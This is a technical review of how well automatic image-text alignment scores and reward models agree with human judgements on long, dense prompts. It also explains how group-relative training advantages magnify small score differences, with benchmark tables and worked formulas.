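On short prompts, ImageReward's average scores ranked six generators in the same order as people did. LPG-Bench allows a similar comparison for several other scores on long prompts, using the average rank of each of its 13 generators over 200 prompts.

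| Score | Rank correlation with the human ranking of generators |
|---|---|
| TIT-Score | 0.93 |
| LMM4LMM | 0.68 |
| VQAScore | 0.63 |
| BLIP2Score | 0.30 |
| FGA-BLIP2 | 0.11 |
| CLIP score | −0.16 |

With 13 generators, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be clearly better than chance, so the last three scores show no reliable agreement with people. People ranked Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Kolors 12th and 13th, but CLIP score ranked them second and third. It also ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ninth, while people ranked it second.

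Independent random errors would largely cancel over 200 prompts, so CLIP score must either carry almost no information about prompt following here or depend more strongly on something else. The cut at 77 tokens may be the cause, because a generator might score higher by leaving out what the prompt requests after that point. The ranking fits this explanation but can't confirm it.

### Checking each element of the prompt

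*LongT2IBench* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well scores agree with people as prompts get longer. Its 3,000 prompts came from users of image generators, GPT-4 and detailed photograph captions, and were spread evenly over five length ranges. They average 82 words, so only the longest are dense prompts. Six generators, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, produced the images.

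The human labels come from a more detailed procedure than a choice between two images:

1. GPT-4 splits the prompt into entities, attributes and relations.
2. Annotators correct the list, and a second check removes prompts on which they disagree.
3. Annotators mark whether the image shows each entity. If an entity is missing, all its attributes and relations count as wrong. Otherwise, they check those too.
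4. Three other annotators review the result and remove images with strong disagreement.

This left about 14,000 images. The human score for an image is the share of elements that it shows correctly:

$$s=\frac{\text{correct entities}+\text{correct attributes}+\text{correct relations}}{\text{all entities, attributes and relations}}$$

If each of the 60 claims in the kitchen prompt counted as one element, a bicycle in the wrong colour would lower the score to 59/60, or 0.98. An image without the bicycle and its basket would miss seven elements (the two objects, their colour and material, and three positions) and score 53/60, or 0.88.

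The next table gives the rank correlation between existing scores and these human scores. Q-Eval-Score is a VLM-based score trained on human ratings.

| Score | 30–50 words | 50–70 | 70–90 | 90–110 | Over 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.540 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.395 | 0.148 |
| VQAScore | 0.504 | 0.333 | 0.270 | 0.195 | 0.242 |
| Q-Eval-Score | 0.470 | 0.460 | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.422 |
| PickScore | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.313 | 0.352 | 0.153 |
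| ImageReward | 0.283 | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.187 | −0.023 |
| CLIP score | 0.224 | 0.349 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.209 |

From the shortest prompts to the longest, HPSv2 drops from first place to fifth in agreement with people, and ImageReward's agreement disappears. CLIP score's agreement hardly changes, but only because it was already weak on the shortest prompts. Q-Eval-Score's agreement also changes little, and it is much higher than CLIP score's.

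Small differences in the table could be due to chance. If Yang and colleagues kept a tenth of the images for testing, each range would contain about 280 images, and a correlation could shift by 0.12 in either direction by chance. VQAScore's rise from 0.195 to 0.242 is well within that margin. The falls of 0.26 or more for HPSv2, VQAScore, PickScore and ImageReward are too large for chance to explain.

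The correlations also appear to combine images from different prompts, and preference training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, so the results may understate how well preference models rank images made from the same prompt. But LPG-Bench avoids this problem, and the preference models did no better there.

HPSv2 and PickScore beat CLIP score in a test with prompts of up to 110 words, although they were worse than CLIP score at judging the match to the prompt in Zhang and colleagues' data. The generators used in the first test may explain the difference. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney followed its prompts relatively well and probably also made more attractive images, so a score that favours attractive images would often pick the better match without measuring the match itself.

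### Why agreement falls with length

Yang and colleagues retrained three older scores on their own long prompts. They also built a new one, LongT2IExpert, by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data.

| Score | 30–50 words | 50–70 | 70–90 | 90–110 | Over 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained | 0.387 | 0.530 | 0.393 | 0.419 | 0.250 |
| ImageReward, retrained | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.384 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
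| FGA-BLIP2, retrained | 0.570 | 0.514 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.126 |
| LongT2IExpert | 0.781 | 0.605 | 0.548 | 0.435 | 0.431 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results above 110 words to the limited input length of the older text encoders. This must be part of the cause for HPSv2 and PickScore, which read only about 58 words. (The paper lists HPSv2 among the scores based on large language models, but HPSv2 uses CLIP's text encoder.) However, the limit doesn't explain the size of the drop very well. HPSv2's correlation falls from 0.395 to 0.148 between the last two ranges, while the share of the prompt it reads falls only modestly, from about 58% of a 100-word prompt to 45% of a 130-word one. VQAScore's correlation also halves, with most of the fall before 90 words, although it doesn't depend on CLIP's text encoder.

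One of Wang and colleagues' examples also shows that the decisive details can come early. The prompt describes a child in an attic looking at a map on an old trunk. The losing images didn't put the map on the trunk or show the child's bright eyes. Both details appear in the first 37 words, well within the window.

The window may matter more as prompts get longer. On LPG-Bench, where CLIP reads less than a quarter of each prompt, the average rank correlation is at most 0.02 for CLIP score, PickScore and HPSv2.1. VQAScore has an average of 0.23, about the same as its correlation in the longest prompt range of *LongT2IBench*. The two benchmarks calculate the correlation differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

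Retraining ImageReward on long prompts doubled its overall correlation with human judgments, from 0.210 to 0.438. But the retrained model's correlation still fell from 0.538 on the shortest prompts to 0.167 on the longest. ImageReward's original training data, which used short prompts, therefore explains much of its low overall agreement with people, but not why agreement falls as prompts get longer.

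**The underlying network.** LongT2IExpert starts from a much larger network and has the highest correlation in every range. The network is not its only advantage, however. Its instructions tell it to check the entities first, then the attributes and relations of those that are present, and only then to give a score. Its training data also include the human labels for each element. The loss combines the two tasks:

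$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{elements}}+10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels for the elements, and the second is the squared error of the overall score.

Yang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured the average of the rank correlation and the linear correlation over all prompt lengths. The full model reached 0.557. It reached 0.516 without the step-by-step instructions and 0.474 without the element labels, which is only slightly above the 0.439 of retrained ImageReward. The larger network alone seems to add little, while learning which elements are wrong seems to add more. These figures combine all lengths, so the network could still matter more on the longest prompts.

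Long prompts are harder to judge because they contain more elements to check. Even LongT2IExpert's correlation with human ratings falls from 0.781 to 0.431 as prompts get longer. Above 110 words, it is hardly better than Q-Eval-Score, which was not trained on this dataset. LongT2IExpert judged 71.9% of entities correctly, but only 47.3% of attributes and 35.2% of relations. It identified 60.7% of the elements shown correctly in the image, but only 25.8% of those shown incorrectly. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, identified 18.6% of the incorrect ones.

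These percentages are low partly because the VLM has to extract the elements from the prompt as well as check them. But a score meant to improve prompt following has to detect errors, and all the VLMs in the comparison struggled to do that.

**A narrower range of quality.** Correlation can also fall when the scoring itself gets no worse. If the human scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and the automatic score adds independent errors with a standard deviation of $e$, the linear correlation is

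$$\rho=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

Suppose a generator gets each element right 80% of the time, independently of the others. With 15 elements, the share of correct elements has a standard deviation of 0.10 across images. With 45 elements, the standard deviation falls to 0.06 because random variation averages out more. If $e$ is 0.10 in both cases, the correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.51.

The real effect is probably smaller, because a missing entity makes several elements wrong at once, so images differ more. Average prompt following also falls with length, which leaves more room for images to differ. Still, a narrower range would affect every score, so it could help explain why even a VLM trained for this task does worse on long prompts.

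Human labels are also noisier on long prompts, because people make more mistakes when there is more to check. Yang and colleagues describe long prompts as a challenge even for human evaluators. To limit the problem, they have annotators judge one element at a time, so that some mistakes average out, and they remove disputed images. That probably makes their test somewhat easier than ordinary use.

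The workload in LPG-Bench was heavier. If all 15 annotators voted on every possible pair, as the voting rules imply, each of them compared 15,600 pairs. Reading one 250-word prompt takes about a minute at 240 words per minute. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed, so the highest accuracy a score could reach isn't clear. If one label in ten were wrong, for example, a score that picked the right image every time would match only 90% of the labels.

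The token window and the short training prompts mainly affect the older scores, and better models can avoid both. The drop that remains in LongT2IExpert's agreement with people must come largely from the other three causes: harder judgements, a narrower range of human scores and noisier labels. Separating these three would require knowing the spread of human scores and the agreement between annotators for each range of prompt lengths.

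### HPSv3 on long prompts

Neither benchmark includes HPSv3, and the HPSv2 results don't carry over to it, because HPSv3 processes the whole prompt and was trained partly on long captions. The best evidence from 2026 is indirect. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, researchers from Arena trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps with HPSv3 as the only reward. The 10,000 training prompts came from users of Arena's public site, where people vote on generated images, and averaged 602 characters, or roughly 100 words.

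On 1,000 other prompts from the same users, the HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while the share of prompt requirements that the images met fell by about 14%. The VLM that checked the requirements had agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 yes-or-no questions about another generator's images. So in this run, a higher HPSv3 score didn't mean better prompt following. We can't infer HPSv3's pairwise accuracy from this result, though, because a score that ranks images well can still be a poor reward.

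The same paper compares public votes with prompt following for 11 commercial generators. It tests prompt following on 310 difficult prompts of about 430 words, each with around 30 requirements. Recraft V4 met 78.7% of the requirements but ranked 29th in the public vote, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 met 60.9% and ranked 15th. The rank correlation between the vote-based scores and the share of requirements met is about 0.65, which supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that a high public ranking fails to predict prompt following. The votes also cover a much wider range of prompts than the test does. Even so, a reward that predicted people's overall preferences perfectly might be only a moderate guide to how well an image follows a long prompt.

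### Images from a single generator

Both long-prompt benchmarks compare images from different generators, whereas training compares several images from the same generator. The scores could therefore agree with people more or less often in training than they do on these benchmarks.

The scores could agree with people more often when the images come from different generators, because such images often differ more in quality. That difference made it much easier for HPSv2 to pick the image people preferred on short prompts. The scores could also agree less often, because a score may be biased towards one generator's look. If CLIP score gives every Stable Diffusion 3.5 image an extra 0.02, it will overrate those images against other generators' images, but the extra 0.02 cancels when all the images come from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

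On ordinary prompts, early preference models helped choose better images from a single generator. In the best-of-64 test by Xu and colleagues, images selected with HPS, HPSv2's predecessor, beat the generator's ordinary output in 67.2% of comparisons, not far behind those selected with PickScore and ImageReward. But the best of 64 images can be much better than an average one, and the judges considered overall quality, not each detail of a long prompt.

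More recent tests also leave part of the question open. Su and colleagues extended their selection test from two generators to four, always choosing among images from the same generator. The order of the existing rewards changed with the generator, and a reward near the top for one could be in the middle for another. A good result on one generator may therefore not apply to the next, even on GenEval's short prompts. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) includes HPSv3 and scores images that differ only in their random seed, but it tests inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing part of an existing picture.

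Another approach is to create pairs of images that differ mainly in how well they follow the prompt. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) generates one image from the correct prompt and another from an altered version, and people check each pair. The 365 pairs cover only spatial relations.

A direct test would use dense prompts, several images per prompt from one generator, and human labels for each element. With 200 prompts and eight images each, it would need 1,600 images, fewer than LPG-Bench, and would provide 5,600 pairs like those compared in group-relative training. No one seems to have published such a test of HPSv3 yet.

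## Small score differences and how training magnifies them

Group-relative training compares each image's score with the scores of other images made from the same prompt to calculate its advantage. The formula for the advantage determines how much a small score difference affects training.

### From scores to advantages

For a group of $G$ images with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the usual advantage of image $i$ is

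$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Suppose four kitchen pictures score 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284. Then $\mu$ is 0.2825 and $\sigma$ is about 0.0011, so the advantages are about -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have a standard deviation a hundred times as large but give the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two images, dividing by $\sigma$ leaves only the sign of the score difference.

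Dividing by the spread lets developers use either HPSv2, whose scores are mostly a little under 0.3, or UnifiedReward, whose scores are around 3, without retuning the training. But it also magnifies noise. A reward model gives the same image the same score every time, so noise here means score differences caused by things that don't matter, such as the exact grain of the oak table.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often an advantage has the right sign despite such noise. If an image is truly better than its group's average by $\Delta$, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $e$, then

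$$P(\text{right sign})=\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{e\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight, the sign is right 86% of the time if $\Delta$ equals $e$, but only 58% of the time if $\Delta$ is a fifth of $e$. The advantages are about equally large in both cases, so a difference that is mostly noise trains the generator as hard as a real one.

Random errors in the reward mainly slow learning, because they largely cancel over many groups. A systematic error, such as a preference for saturated colour, keeps pushing the model in the same direction. If the images in each group hardly differ otherwise, the most saturated one will get the highest advantage.

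A reward of 0 or 1 limits the magnification, because the spread in a group of eight with at least one success and one failure is always between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on language models that recommend products, contrasts this with fractional rewards, whose spread can be so small that a single vote out of 40 could produce the same advantage as all 40 votes. One training run with fractional rewards diverged, but another with an added control on length trained normally, so the paper treats the problem as a worst case.

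### Leaving out the division

The simplest alternative is to subtract the average and stop there. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this variant under the name Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"):

$$A_i=r_i-\mu$$

The highest advantage is then 0.0015 in the first group of kitchen pictures and 0.15 in the second. A group with nearly equal scores hardly changes the generator, which is sensible if its differences are mostly noise.

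Removing the division by the standard deviation is less sensible when score differences are small but real, or when success is rare. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a large group's influence on training is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and to $p(1-p)$ without it. If one kitchen picture in eight includes the bicycle, then with the division the group has 66% of the influence of an evenly split group, and without it, 44%. On a dense prompt, many details will appear this rarely.

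Leaving out the division also makes the penalty for drift stronger relative to the reward. Advantages near 0.001 make the reward term about 900 times smaller, so the same $\beta$ would keep the generator almost exactly where it started, and a developer would have to lower $\beta$ to compensate. If every group has a similarly small spread, the division matters less, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale the update anyway. The division then mainly affects how much groups count relative to one another.

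Dividing by the spread of the whole batch is a compromise that adjusts to the score's scale without boosting the groups with the smallest differences. It's also steadier, since eight images give only a rough estimate of the spread. For normally distributed scores, that estimate is typically off by about a quarter. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) analyses this error. In the recommendation experiments, training on fractional rewards kept improving with the batch's spread, though one model did better with each group's own spread.

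### Win rates in place of scores

*Pref-GRPO* attributes reward hacking to the division and calls the magnified differences an "illusory advantage". The paper reports training FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. The images for each prompt started from the same noise and differed only because of randomness added during denoising, which probably made them more alike than images started from different noise.

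With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated and collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more gradually towards an unnaturally dark style. The researchers found that scores within a group varied less with HPSv2 than with UnifiedReward, and they link this to HPSv2 failing sooner.

That comparison is weak evidence, because the two scores use different scales. Multiplying every HPSv2 score by ten would make its spread ten times as large and leave all the advantages unchanged. The spread matters only relative to the score's errors, which the researchers didn't measure. They also didn't report an HPSv2 run without the division, which would have tested their explanation most directly. Random noise alone would not push colours steadily in one direction, so HPSv2 must have favoured saturated images to begin with, though the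 division may have made the collapse faster.

Their solution is to compare images in pairs. UnifiedReward-Think, the version of UnifiedReward trained to compare two images, picks the better image in every pair from a group. The reward is the image's win rate:

$$w_i=\frac{\text{number of comparisons won by image } i}{G-1}$$

The win rates then go through the same formula as before, including the division. The paper emphasises that win rates are more spread out than scores, but this can't explain the improvement by itself. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again give advantages of -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

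Win rates do limit the effect of an extreme score. If the best kitchen picture scored 0.350 instead of 0.284, the ordinary advantages would be about -0.61, -0.58, -0.54 and 1.73. With win rates, they would stay at -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. An image that exploits the score therefore gets a smaller advantage, but the tiny differences among the other three have more effect.

The table shows the results on three tests of prompt following and on a separate aesthetic score.

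| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 46.8 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP score | 61.8 | 64.9 | 49.2 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 67.3 | 50.2 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | not reported | 6.35 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 51.9 | 6.52 |

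Training with HPSv2 as the reward worsened prompt following on all three tests but slightly raised the aesthetic score, ImageReward and PickScore. Checking one preference score against another would not have revealed the decline.

The fifth row separates the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. The researchers kept the same judge and computed win rates from ordinary UnifiedReward scores. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images but raised the UniGenBench score by only 0.7 points. Switching to direct comparisons added another 5.1 points. Win rates thus seem to help mainly with stability, while most of the gain in prompt following comes from a judge that compares two images directly.

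The comparisons don't have to be perfect. Reversing a random 10% of them lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random reversals are a mild test, though, since they favour no particular kind of image.

The largest gains over UnifiedReward were in rendering text, from 34.4 to 47.1, and in logical reasoning, from 32.1 to 44.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both, and in a check of 400 judgements across all categories, it agreed with the majority of five people 83% of the time. Each UniGenBench prompt has only one to five points to check, so these results are weak evidence about prompts with sixty claims.

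Eight images form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120, so computation time grows quickly with group size. The rewards took 7 seconds per training step to compute instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 instead of 5 with groups of sixteen.

### HPSv3++

*HPSv3++* (2026) keeps a single score per image and tries to widen the spread of those scores. It reports that the spread of HPSv3 scores within groups fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during training, as the generator's images became more alike. Because training divides score differences by this spread, the same difference counts about 1.3 times as much at the end of training as at the start.

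The HPDv3++ dataset contains new human judgements of images generated by Qwen-Image, with about 185,000 prompts and six images per prompt. Annotators picked the best and worst image for each prompt twice, once for text following and once for aesthetics. The text-following instructions covered counts, actions, positions and lettering. After filtering, about 95,000 text-following pairs and 117,000 aesthetic pairs remained.

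This addresses two weaknesses of the earlier datasets. Both images in each pair come from the same generator, as in training, and an image no longer gets the text-following label just because it looks better. The English prompts average 61 words, with a median of 32, so some are dense but most are not. The best and worst of six images also differ more than a typical pair does, so accuracy on these pairs probably overstates accuracy in training.

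Training the reward model took two stages. In the first, the researchers moved HPSv3 to a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained it on both kinds of labels. To preserve what it had learned from HPSv3's data, they computed one gradient on the new data, $g_{\text{new}}$, and one on the old, $g_{\text{ref}}$. Whenever the two conflicted, meaning that their dot product was negative, they removed the conflicting part:

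$$g=g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

The second stage gave the scoring head two more inputs: an estimate of the generator's ability, based on its images, and a number for how far the generator's training has progressed. This stage reused the aesthetic pairs and added unlabelled images from several generators and from different points in training. One term of the loss, $-\log(1+\sigma)$, falls as the spread of scores within each group grows. Other terms keep the spread within limits and rank images from different generators.

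| Pairwise accuracy (%) | HPDv3 | HPDv3++, aesthetics | HPDv3++, text following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 on the newer VLM | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After the first stage | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After the second stage | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

HPSv3's 73.3% may overstate its accuracy. The test excludes pairs where both HPSv3 and another VLM disagreed with the human label, which removes some of HPSv3's own mistakes.

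The rise in text-following accuracy in the second stage is harder to explain, because the only human labels in that stage were for aesthetics. Both kinds of label also train the same output, so the generator still receives a single score, which doesn't show whether an image did well for its bicycle or for its light.

The researchers then trained three generators with each reward for 500 steps, mostly with settings that brought out the differences between the rewards. The table gives GenEval accuracy. The untrained FLUX.1-dev scores far higher here than in *Pref-GRPO*, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.

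| Generator | Reward | Start (%) | Best (%) | Step 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 94.7 | 97.0 at step 500 | 97.0 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 94.7 | 97.6 at step 300 | 96.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 87.0 | 89.3 at step 200 | 82.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 87.0 | 90.8 at step 400 | 90.3 |
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 86.9 | 87.1 at step 100 | 80.3 |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 86.9 | 87.3 at step 100 | 83.1 |

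HPSv3++ had a clear advantage on FLUX.1-dev, where HPSv3 eventually made prompt following worse than before training. On Qwen-Image the difference was small and reversed by the end, and on SDXL both rewards did harm after step 100. Twelve people compared images from the two trained versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that generators can still exploit HPSv3++.

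### Does a wider spread mean better judgement?

In the same kind of training, the spread of HPSv3's scores fell while that of HPSv3++'s scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The researchers present this rise as a better ability to tell images apart. But if the images are becoming more alike, accurate scores should move closer together, so HPSv3's falling spread is not necessarily a fault.

Some of the increase also comes from the input for training progress. Changing only that input, with the images fixed, raised the average spread for SDXL images from 1.24 to 1.60. If the input multiplies all the differences by the same factor, the division cancels that factor and the advantages stay the same.

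The researchers also trained the first-stage model directly for a larger or smaller spread in its scores. Increasing the spread left accuracy on HPDv3 at about 77.5%, while reducing it lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%. A very small spread may therefore hide real differences, but increasing the spread doesn't add information. Even if a coin toss decided every pairwise comparison among eight images, their win rates would have a spread of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfectly consistent ranking.

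Some evidence points the other way. The first stage doubled the spread of scores on Qwen-Image's output, from 2.79 to 5.63, and accuracy on pairs of images from that generator rose too. The spread hardly changed on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the earlier training data already covered. This fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger score difference means a more confident prediction of which image people will choose.

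With a spread of 0.82, two images in a group typically differ by about 0.9, which corresponds to a predicted 72% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. With a spread of 2.67, the predicted chance is about 95%. Annotators for HPDv3 agreed only 76.5% of the time on average, often about images from different generators. They seem unlikely to agree 95% of the time on increasingly similar images from a single generator.

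### Why dense prompts may make this worse

Images for a single prompt also become more alike as the prompt gets longer. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) built LPD-Bench, a test set of 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words each, for *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*. They generated six images per prompt from different random seeds, then did the same with only the first sentence or the first few sentences of each prompt.

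They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. It starts from a table of similarities between the $n$ images. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by $n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

The score ranges from 1, for six identical images, to 6, for six with nothing in common. It fell as prompts got longer for all the generators tested, quickly at first and then more slowly. On the full prompts, Qwen-Image averaged only 1.73 or 1.32, depending on the network that measured similarity, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 2.14 or 1.92.

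Some drop in variety is expected, because each added detail rules out some images. But Ruan and colleagues also found less variation in details the prompt left open, such as a person's hairstyle or the composition of the background. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) also describes varied images as easier to find for short prompts, though its main result is a method that increases variety at every prompt length tested.

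Neither paper measures reward scores, so the link to training is an inference. If a dense prompt produces eight very similar images of a kitchen, their scores will probably be close, and dividing by their spread will magnify whatever differences remain. With a similarity score such as CLIP score, the useful differences, those caused by real mistakes in an image, are already small on dense prompts.

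This may not harm training if similar images also get similar errors, because the useful differences would still stand out after the division. The risk is greatest if the score's errors stay the same size while the real differences shrink. For example, two nearly identical images of a kitchen can differ in whether the middle mug has a chipped rim, and a score that misses the chip will rank them by something else.

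More varied images might give the reward larger differences to score. Ruan and colleagues' method, PromptMoG, slightly alters the encoded prompt for each image. On Qwen-Image it raised the lower of the two Vendi scores from 1.32 to 1.49, while prompt following, as scored by a VLM, fell from 86.6 to 84.8. That loss matters for finished images but could be acceptable in training, because the generator learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. Ruan and colleagues did not try the method in training.

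## Rewards built to check a dense prompt in detail

If two pictures of the same kitchen differ only in whether one mug has a chipped rim, a useful reward has to detect that difference and ignore almost everything else. Preference training prepares a model poorly for this. On short captions, Su and colleagues found that a plain VLM distinguished right descriptions from wrong ones more reliably than HPSv3 did. Several rewards therefore use a VLM without preference training, and they differ in the task they give it.

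| Method | What the VLM does with a kitchen picture | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | grades how well the picture matches the prompt | the grade, such as 8 out of 10 |
| VQAScore | answers whether the picture shows the whole prompt | the probability of "Yes" |
| Question lists (TIFA, DSG) | answers dozens of separate questions, such as "Is there a bicycle?" | the share of expected answers |
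| TIT-Score | describes the picture without access to the prompt | the similarity between the description and the prompt |
| PromptEcho | computes how probable each word of the prompt is, given the picture | the average log probability |

### Asking for a grade

The most direct method is to ask a VLM to grade how well the image matches the prompt and use the number it writes as the reward. Liu and colleagues, who developed PromptEcho at Alibaba, call this InferScore and used it as a control. They trained the generator Z-Image on the same captions, once with InferScore as the reward and once with PromptEcho, using the VLM Qwen3-VL-32B for both.

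Another VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared images from the trained and untrained generators on 2,000 dense prompts. The generator trained on grades won 28.0% of the comparisons, lost 31.3% and tied the rest. Its net win rate of -3.3 points is just within what chance could produce over 2,000 comparisons. Its GenEval score rose from 0.75 to 0.76. On TIIF-Bench, a test of detailed instructions, it lost 2.5 points on the short prompts and gained 1.5 on the long ones.

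Liu and colleagues blame this mainly on the VLM often giving all the images for a prompt the same grade. If all eight kitchen pictures get an 8, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. If one gets a 9, only that picture gets a positive advantage. The 9 may be an accident, since the VLM samples its answer and can give the same picture a different grade the next time.

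Ties are also the likely reason that direct grading did so badly on LPG-Bench, although Wang and colleagues blame unstable scoring and don't state how they counted ties. If a VLM gives equal grades to a share $\tau$ of the pairs and the evaluation counts these as errors, then

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-\tau)\,a$$

where $a$ is the accuracy on the remaining pairs. With $a=60\%$, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's result of 4.1% means that it gave equal grades to 93% of the pairs. Counting each tie as half right would raise its accuracy to about 51%, which is still no better than guessing. A finer scale may not help much. Wang and colleagues also tried asking for precise scores and report that many VLMs then showed only "pseudo-precision".

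### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore avoids most ties by using a probability in place of a written answer. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, insert the prompt $c$ into a fixed question, $q(c)$: "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The VLM receives the question and the image $x$, and the score is the probability it assigns to "Yes":

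$$\mathrm{VQAScore}(x,c)=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid x,q(c))$$

Because the VLM processes the whole sentence together with the image, the score depends on how the words fit together. Lin and colleagues tested this on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A score passes an item only if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. With a VLM that Lin and colleagues trained themselves, VQAScore passed 46.0% of the items, compared with 7.8% for CLIP score, 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people.

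The method also improves with a better VLM. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) ran it on Qwen3.5-27B, and it passed 75.5% of the items.

On a dense prompt, one probability has to cover sixty claims. The strictly correct answer is "No" both for a kitchen picture that lacks only the chipped rim and for one that lacks the bicycle, the cat and the woman. A VLM could therefore give both pictures nearly the same probability, close to 0 if it is strict or close to 1 if it is lenient.

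One of Wang and colleagues' examples looks like the lenient case. For a long prompt about a figure on a clifftop, VQAScore gave 0.909 to the image that people ranked first of 13, 0.923 to the one ranked eighth and 0.893 to the one ranked last. They picked the example to illustrate the problem, so it may be worse than average, though VQAScore was only moderately accurate on the whole benchmark.

### A list of questions

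TIFA and DSG check the claims separately, in three steps:

1. A language model turns the prompt into questions. TIFA also derives an expected answer to each one from the prompt. DSG asks only yes-or-no questions and always expects "Yes".
2. A VLM answers each question from the image.
3. The score is the share of the $K$ questions on which the VLM gives the expected answer $y_k$:

$$S(x,c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_k=y_k]$$

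For the kitchen prompt, the list might include "How many mugs are there?" and "Is the kettle copper?" Unlike a single score, the answers show a developer which details are wrong.

A long list gives the VLM many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it has 40 questions and the VLM answers each correctly 95% of the time. The VLM then gives two wrong answers per image on average, and the chance of an error-free list is

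$$0.95^{40}\approx 0.13$$

Even 95% may be optimistic, since the VLM that checked prompt requirements for Arena agreed with a human annotator 91.9% of the time. At that rate, a list would contain about three wrong answers, and only 3% of lists would have no errors.

These mistakes matter most when two pictures are nearly the same. Suppose one kitchen picture is entirely correct and the other lacks only the chipped rim. If the VLM is 95% accurate and its errors are independent, the correct picture scores higher 59% of the time, ties 19% of the time, and scores lower in the remaining cases. If the second picture instead lacks the bicycle and its basket, seven answers should change, and the correct picture scores higher more than 99% of the time. A question list can therefore be very good at detecting missing objects but unreliable on a single small detail. In practice it may do better on small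 details, because a VLM that mistakes the oak table for pine in one picture will often do the same in the other, and the two errors cancel.

Errors also come from the questions themselves. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG's questions included "is the someone talking on the phone?", which doesn't help establish who is angry. Lin and colleagues also found that the VLM LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80% of the DSG questions on Winoground for which the right answer was "No". This bias would be especially harmful on dense prompts, because generators mostly fail by leaving things out, and the VLM would count missing objects as present.

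With the same VLM, VQAScore passed 46.0% of the items on Winoground, TIFA 16.0% and DSG 9.8%. DSG scored below the guessing rate, probably because its question lists often gave the right and wrong matches equal scores.

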